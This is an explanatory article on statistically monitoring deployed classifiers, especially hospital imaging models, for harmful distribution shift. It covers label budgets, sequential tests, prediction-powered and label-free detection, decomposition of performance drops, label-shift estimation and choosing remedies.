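A classifier's accuracy could be 35% or 90% on the same unlabelled films, so a hospital has to label some new cases to measure it. The hospital can usually label only a few at a time, and it has to keep checking for as long as the classifier is in use. If accuracy has fallen, the labels also help to show why. The cause matters because a remedy for one problem, such as adjusting the threshold when fewer patients are ill, does nothing for another, such as a broken data feed.

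### How many labels an audit needs

The simplest audit is to pick recent cases at random, have experts label them and count the classifier's errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading that count can be. With n random cases, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at most δ. For δ = 5% and n = 600, this margin is five percentage points. If the classifier is right on 88% of 600 random films, the hospital can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, and a margin of one point takes about 15,000.

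The figure of 600 labels is conservative because the inequality holds for every possible accuracy, so the accuracy need not be known in advance. Measured accuracy varies less from sample to sample for a classifier that is right 90% of the time than for one that is right half the time. For the more accurate classifier, the usual normal approximation gives a five-point margin with only about 100 labels.

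Collecting more labels does not correct a biased sample. If only patients the classifier flagged get a follow-up scan, for example, the labelled cases will include its false alarms but none of the patients it missed.

### Checking again and again

Suppose a hospital tests a fresh sample every month at the 5% level and the classifier's accuracy never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the hospital pools each month's labels with the earlier ones, this chance rises more slowly but still increases with every check. A Bonferroni correction for the number of planned checks controls false alarms, but it makes the test less sensitive than it needs to be, because pooled samples overlap and their results are strongly correlated.

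Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a test designed for continuous checking:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as a five-point rise in the error rate.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the old error rate from held-out data.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
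4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound in step 3 has to hold at all checks simultaneously with high probability, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the hospital checks. Any shift that keeps the error rate within the tolerance counts as harmless, even if the inputs look completely different. The method needs independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and it allows labels to arrive late.

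A crude version of the lower bound shows how this is possible. If the total allowed probability of a false alarm is δ, the hospital can allot δ/2 to the first check, δ/6 to the second and δ/(k(k+1)) to the k-th. These amounts never add up to more than δ. With 100 new labels a month and δ = 2.5%, the margin after a year is 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 for a single test on the same 1,200 labels.

The next table shows this crude bound for a classifier that had a 10% error rate on 10,000 held-out films, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The calculations assume that each sample contains exactly the expected number of errors.

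| Error rate after the shift | Months to alarm, shift at the start | Months to alarm, shift after one good year |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 2 | 15 |
| 25% | 5 | 26 |
| 20% | 43 | 93 |

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which shorten these delays, but large falls are still much quicker to detect than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay of a related method is shorter when error increases more.

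The last column is worse because the test tracks the average error since deployment, so low error in the first year offsets high error in the second. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. The hospital then has to accept a different guarantee, which covers the average time until a false alarm.

### Adding a second model's guesses to a few labels

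Labels are scarce, but a second model can guess them for thousands of cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use such guesses without trusting them. In each round, their method does the following:

1. A labelling model guesses the labels of many unlabelled cases, and the monitor calculates the classifier's apparent error rate against those guesses.
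2. On the few cases with true labels, the monitor compares the classifier's true error rate with its apparent one.
3. The monitor adds the difference to the apparent error rate from step 1.
4. It averages these estimates over all rounds so far and applies the same kind of lower bound and alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Suppose the labelling model disagrees with the classifier on 18% of 1,500 unlabelled films. On 100 labelled films, the two disagree on 20, but the classifier is wrong on 24. The estimated error rate is 18% + (24% − 20%) = 22%.

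A poor labelling model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the labelled cases correct its mistakes on average. The limit on false alarms therefore holds however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases in each round come from the same population. The method can also multiply the guessed part by a weight set from earlier rounds, so that it relies less on a labelling model whose guesses have been uninformative.

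In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at about step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a second test, on a language model answering questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530.

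These savings are useful but modest, and they depend on the labelling model. When the method relied fully on the guesses, the weakest of five labelling models brought the second alarm forward only to step 528, while GPT-4.1 brought it forward to step 461. Guesses can even delay the alarm, because adding and subtracting them widens the range of possible estimates, which the bound must allow for. Most of the experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer for an alarm with either method.

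The deployed classifier can supply the guesses itself, but counting its errors against them would always give zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a squared loss on its probabilities, and the alarm in the image test came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone. This monitor also tracks the average since deployment, so it can miss a brief failure.

### D3M: watching for disagreement without labels

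Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to recognise harmful shift from unlabelled cases alone. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), makes use of underspecification. If classifiers that fit the old data equally well differ much more on the new cases than on the old, the old data no longer settle what the right answers are, and the deployed classifier may be wrong. The method has three stages:

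1. **Train.** The developer trains the classifier with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each input, not a single set of scores.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws many batches of held-out cases from the training domain. For each batch it samples many alternative sets of answers, measures how often each set differs from the classifier's own answers, and records the highest disagreement.
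3. **Deploy.** The monitor repeats this calculation on a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is unusually large compared with the recorded values.

For instance, if the highest disagreement was below 12% in 90% of the calibration batches, a new batch where it reached 19% would trigger an alarm at the 10% significance level. The hospital can install the classifier without the training data, which helps with privacy.

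Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall. The table shows how often each method detected the fall, first with 10 new cases and then with 50.

| Method | Heart disease at other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Camelyon17 tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% → 69% | 40% → 74% | 89% → 99% |
| Detectron | 24% → 82% | 37% → 83% | 97% → 96% |
| Two-sample test on the classifier's scores | 13% → 46% | 7% → 12% | 16% → 87% |

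Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree with the classifier and needs the original training data each time. D3M did about as well with much less work, but its results were less consistent. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

A monitor also must not raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. These three datasets cannot test that, so Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell, and D3M detected the fall about as well as the best alternatives.

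The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and labels does not change. If doctors redefine a disease but the patients stay the same, the inputs do not change and D3M raises no alarm. D3M also cannot distinguish the three explanations of the two-feature example, because all three produce the same inputs. If the sampled answers follow the classifier's own probabilities, they differ from its answers on about 10% of cases before the shift and 17% after it. With enough cases, D3M would raise an alarm even if the stable feature had broken and the classifier was still right 90% of the time.

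D3M can miss a harmful shift even when the relation has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the alternative classifiers disagree as much on old cases as on new ones, D3M's detection rate is about as low as its false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. Such misses are less likely when the classifier has a lower in-domain error, because fewer alternatives fit the old data equally well. D3M is therefore better used to prompt early labelling of a batch than to replace regular labelling.

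### The argument for formal monitoring in hospitals

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The paper describes current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, so a decline in performance may harm patients before anyone notices it.

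One proposal is to make each check a statistical test with stated error rates. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed and, if so, whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. It then looks for the patients most affected and collects labels from them. Performance can be compared with the old level or with a fixed minimum, and the two tests can disagree. For example, a classifier that drops from 95% to 89% fails a test that allows a five-point fall but passes one that requires at least 85%.

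One alternative is to let the classifier keep learning from new cases. Dolin and colleagues object that this needs frequent labels, that the classifier can fit random fluctuations, and that regulators expect a version they can reproduce and audit. Another alternative is Bayesian change-point detection, which estimates when a change occurred. But it depends on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in clinics, and it does not show which patients the change affected.

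Their case for stated error rates is convincing, since a hospital cannot judge an alarm without knowing how often false ones occur. The two-stage order is riskier, because if the first stage checks only the inputs, a change in the definition of the disease will never trigger the second. Dolin and colleagues include a test for a changed relation between inputs and labels, but that test needs labels. The hospital should therefore label a small random sample on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs appear to have changed.

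### Splitting a fall between inputs and relation

Once labels confirm a fall in performance, the hospital needs to know how much of it comes from different patients and how much from a different relation between films and diagnoses. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for dividing the fall between these two causes. In an invented example, a classifier's error rate rises from 8.75% to 23.75%.

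| Patients | Share, old | Share, new | Error rate, old | Error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-in | 75% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Emergency | 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Children | 0% | 50% | unknown | 30% |

The old data contain no children, so nobody can say whether children's films have changed their meaning. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two periods on a shared mix of patients that gives most weight to types common in both. If a type has share p in the old data and q in the new, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). Here the shared mix is 60% walk-in and 40% emergency. The calculation then changes one thing at a time:

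| Patient mix | Error rates used | Average error | Increase | Meaning of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8.75% | | |
| Shared | Old | 11% | 2.25 points | More of the familiar but difficult cases |
| Shared | New | 16% | 5 points | A changed relation between inputs and labels |
| New | New | 23.75% | 7.75 points | Cases rare or absent in training |

Changed inputs account for 10 of the 15 points and the changed relation for 5. Cai and colleagues point out that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary, so the exact size of each part should not be given too much weight.

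When there are too many features to list every type of patient, developers can use a domain classifier to estimate the probability that each case came from the new data. To imitate the shared mix, they weight old cases by their probability of being new and new cases by their probability of being old, after allowing for unequal sample sizes. They need enough new labels to measure accuracy, but fewer than they would need to train another classifier.

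Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, predicting whether people were employed.

| Training data → new data | Main part of the fall | Remedy | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education not recorded | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| People aged 25 or under → everyone | Cases absent in training | Train on people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
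| Too many people aged 25 or under → everyone | Changed inputs, with more from familiar cases | Reweight the old data and retrain | 69% → 80% |

The researchers constructed these shifts, so they knew which remedy to try. The Maryland case also shows that the split depends on which inputs are recorded. People in Maryland were better educated, but because the model's inputs did not include education, this difference in the people looked like a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

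Cai and colleagues examined a method that makes a network's features similar on old and new satellite images. It reduced the part of the fall in performance due to changed features but increased the part due to a changed relation between features and labels, and the network did no better overall.

Labels also make it possible to distinguish the two shifts that the unlabelled methods could not tell apart in the two-feature example. If the shortcut has flipped, the classifier's error rises by 55 points, and the split attributes 43 of them to a changed relation. It attributes none to the relation if only the mix of cases has changed.

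### Estimating label shift from the confusion matrix

When the only change is in how common each class is, the developer can measure it without new labels. The method needs the classifier's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. Take the hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abnormal films and wrongly flags 25% of normal ones. If a share π of the films is abnormal, it flags

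0.90·π + 0.25·(1 − π)

of them. If it flags 43.1% of the new films, then π = (0.431 − 0.25)/0.65, or about 28%. With more classes there is one such equation for each possible answer, and the developer solves them together.

The developer can then correct the classifier's probabilities. Suppose 48.4% of the training films were abnormal and the classifier gives a new film a 60% chance of being abnormal, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the new odds of disease and dividing by the odds of disease in the training films gives 0.62 to 1, a probability of 38%.

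The calculation is unstable if the classifier is weak. Here, an error of one point in the share of flagged films moves the estimate by about 1.5 points. If the classifier caught 50% of abnormal films and flagged 45% of normal ones, the same error would move it by 20 points.

The estimate also goes wrong if the abnormal or normal films look different. Suppose a new scanner raises the share of normal films wrongly flagged from 25% to 40%, while the share of patients who are ill stays at 48.4%. The classifier flags 64.2% of the films, and the formula gives a disease rate of 60%. Correcting the probabilities to match that rate would then cause even more false alarms. Dolin and colleagues recommend this kind of estimate, called Black Box Shift Estimation, for judging the size of a label shift. To check whether each class still looks the same, they suggest comparing old and new cases within each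 class, which requires labels.

### Finding out which fault is worth repairing

A change in a classifier's input data may come from a data-processing error rather than a change in people's behavior. For example, a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave might notice that listening activity has dropped. Listeners may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, listening may be unchanged, and the software that combines the service's tables may have failed to find some users' records and filled in zeros.

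Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that estimates of a classifier's F1 score are less accurate when they assume the wrong source of change. Reweighting old cases to match the new data, which assumes that the people changed, gave an estimate that was off by 0.01 after a real drop in activity but by 0.16 after a failed table join. A method that assumes only the recording changed was off by 0.41 after the drop in activity and by 0.05 after the failed join.

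Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases whose labels are known:

1. Use the data system's records to identify each fault, for example a join that fails for 30% of users.
2. Recreate the faults in the old data, in this case by removing the same fields for a random 30% of users and filling them in as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current users, using only fields that the faults did not affect.
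4. Run the classifier and score it against the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
5. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

If the estimated accuracy is 71% with both faults present, 72% with only the first repaired, and 79% with only the second repaired, the engineers should start with the second, even if the first affects more users.

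Leest and colleagues checked the estimates by inserting known faults into real datasets. For missing data in the subscription example, assuming that a repair would not improve F1 gave an average error of 3.3 points. Recreating the fault reduced the error to 2.4 points, and recreating it while also matching the current users reduced it to 1.6. Matching the users lowered the average error for every dataset, type of fault and measure they reported.

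They also followed the subscription model for 12 weeks, during which five faults occurred. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the largest gain by far came from correcting the units of money, although a test that ignored changes in the users gave this repair a slightly negative value. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity figures would have lowered F1, because the classifier would have caught fewer of the people who left.

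The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. It can only recreate faults that someone has identified, and its reweighting assumes that users who have similar values in the unaffected fields still behave similarly. The researchers simulated all the faults, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on real ones. But labels in this example took 37 days to arrive, and even an imperfect estimate of which repair to make first is useful while waiting for them.

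### Choosing a response

| Diagnosis | Response | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Classes more or less common | Recalibrate the probabilities and threshold | A labelled sample shows similar hit and false-alarm rates to before |
| More of the familiar but difficult cases | Reweight the old data and retrain | The old data contain enough of these cases |
| Cases rare or absent in training | Label such cases and retrain | The new labels follow the old definitions |
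| A changed relation | Collect new labels and retrain, or add a missing input | The change is not a recording fault |
| A fault in the data system | Repair it | The estimated gain is worth the work |
| A shortcut that no longer works | Switch to a runner-up that does not use it | The runner-up is better on new labelled cases |
| Accuracy below the minimum and no tested remedy | Withdraw the classifier | Staff can take over its work |

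An alarm about the deployed classifier doesn't show whether another classifier would do better. At Hospital P in the first example, classifier A lost 22 points and was still the best of the three. The hospital should therefore run the second-best classifier in the background and score both on every film it labels.

This comparison can need far fewer labels than an audit. In the two-feature example, once the shortcut has flipped, the stable classifier will be right and the shortcut classifier wrong on about ten of 20 labelled films, and the reverse will happen on about two. A split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the two classifiers were equally good. If the hospital repeats the comparison every month, it needs a sequential test here too.

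Faster detection also strengthens the case for starting with the shortcut classifier. In the earlier 12-month example, where the shift took two months to notice, the shortcut classifier was the better one to start with unless the chance of a shift was above 64%. With 100 labels arriving promptly each month, even the crude sequential test would detect that fall at the first check, and the threshold would rise to 78%.

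Labelling cases and retraining on them takes time. If the runner-up is also below the minimum, the hospital should return the work to its staff until a new version passes a test on recent films that the developer did not use for retraining.
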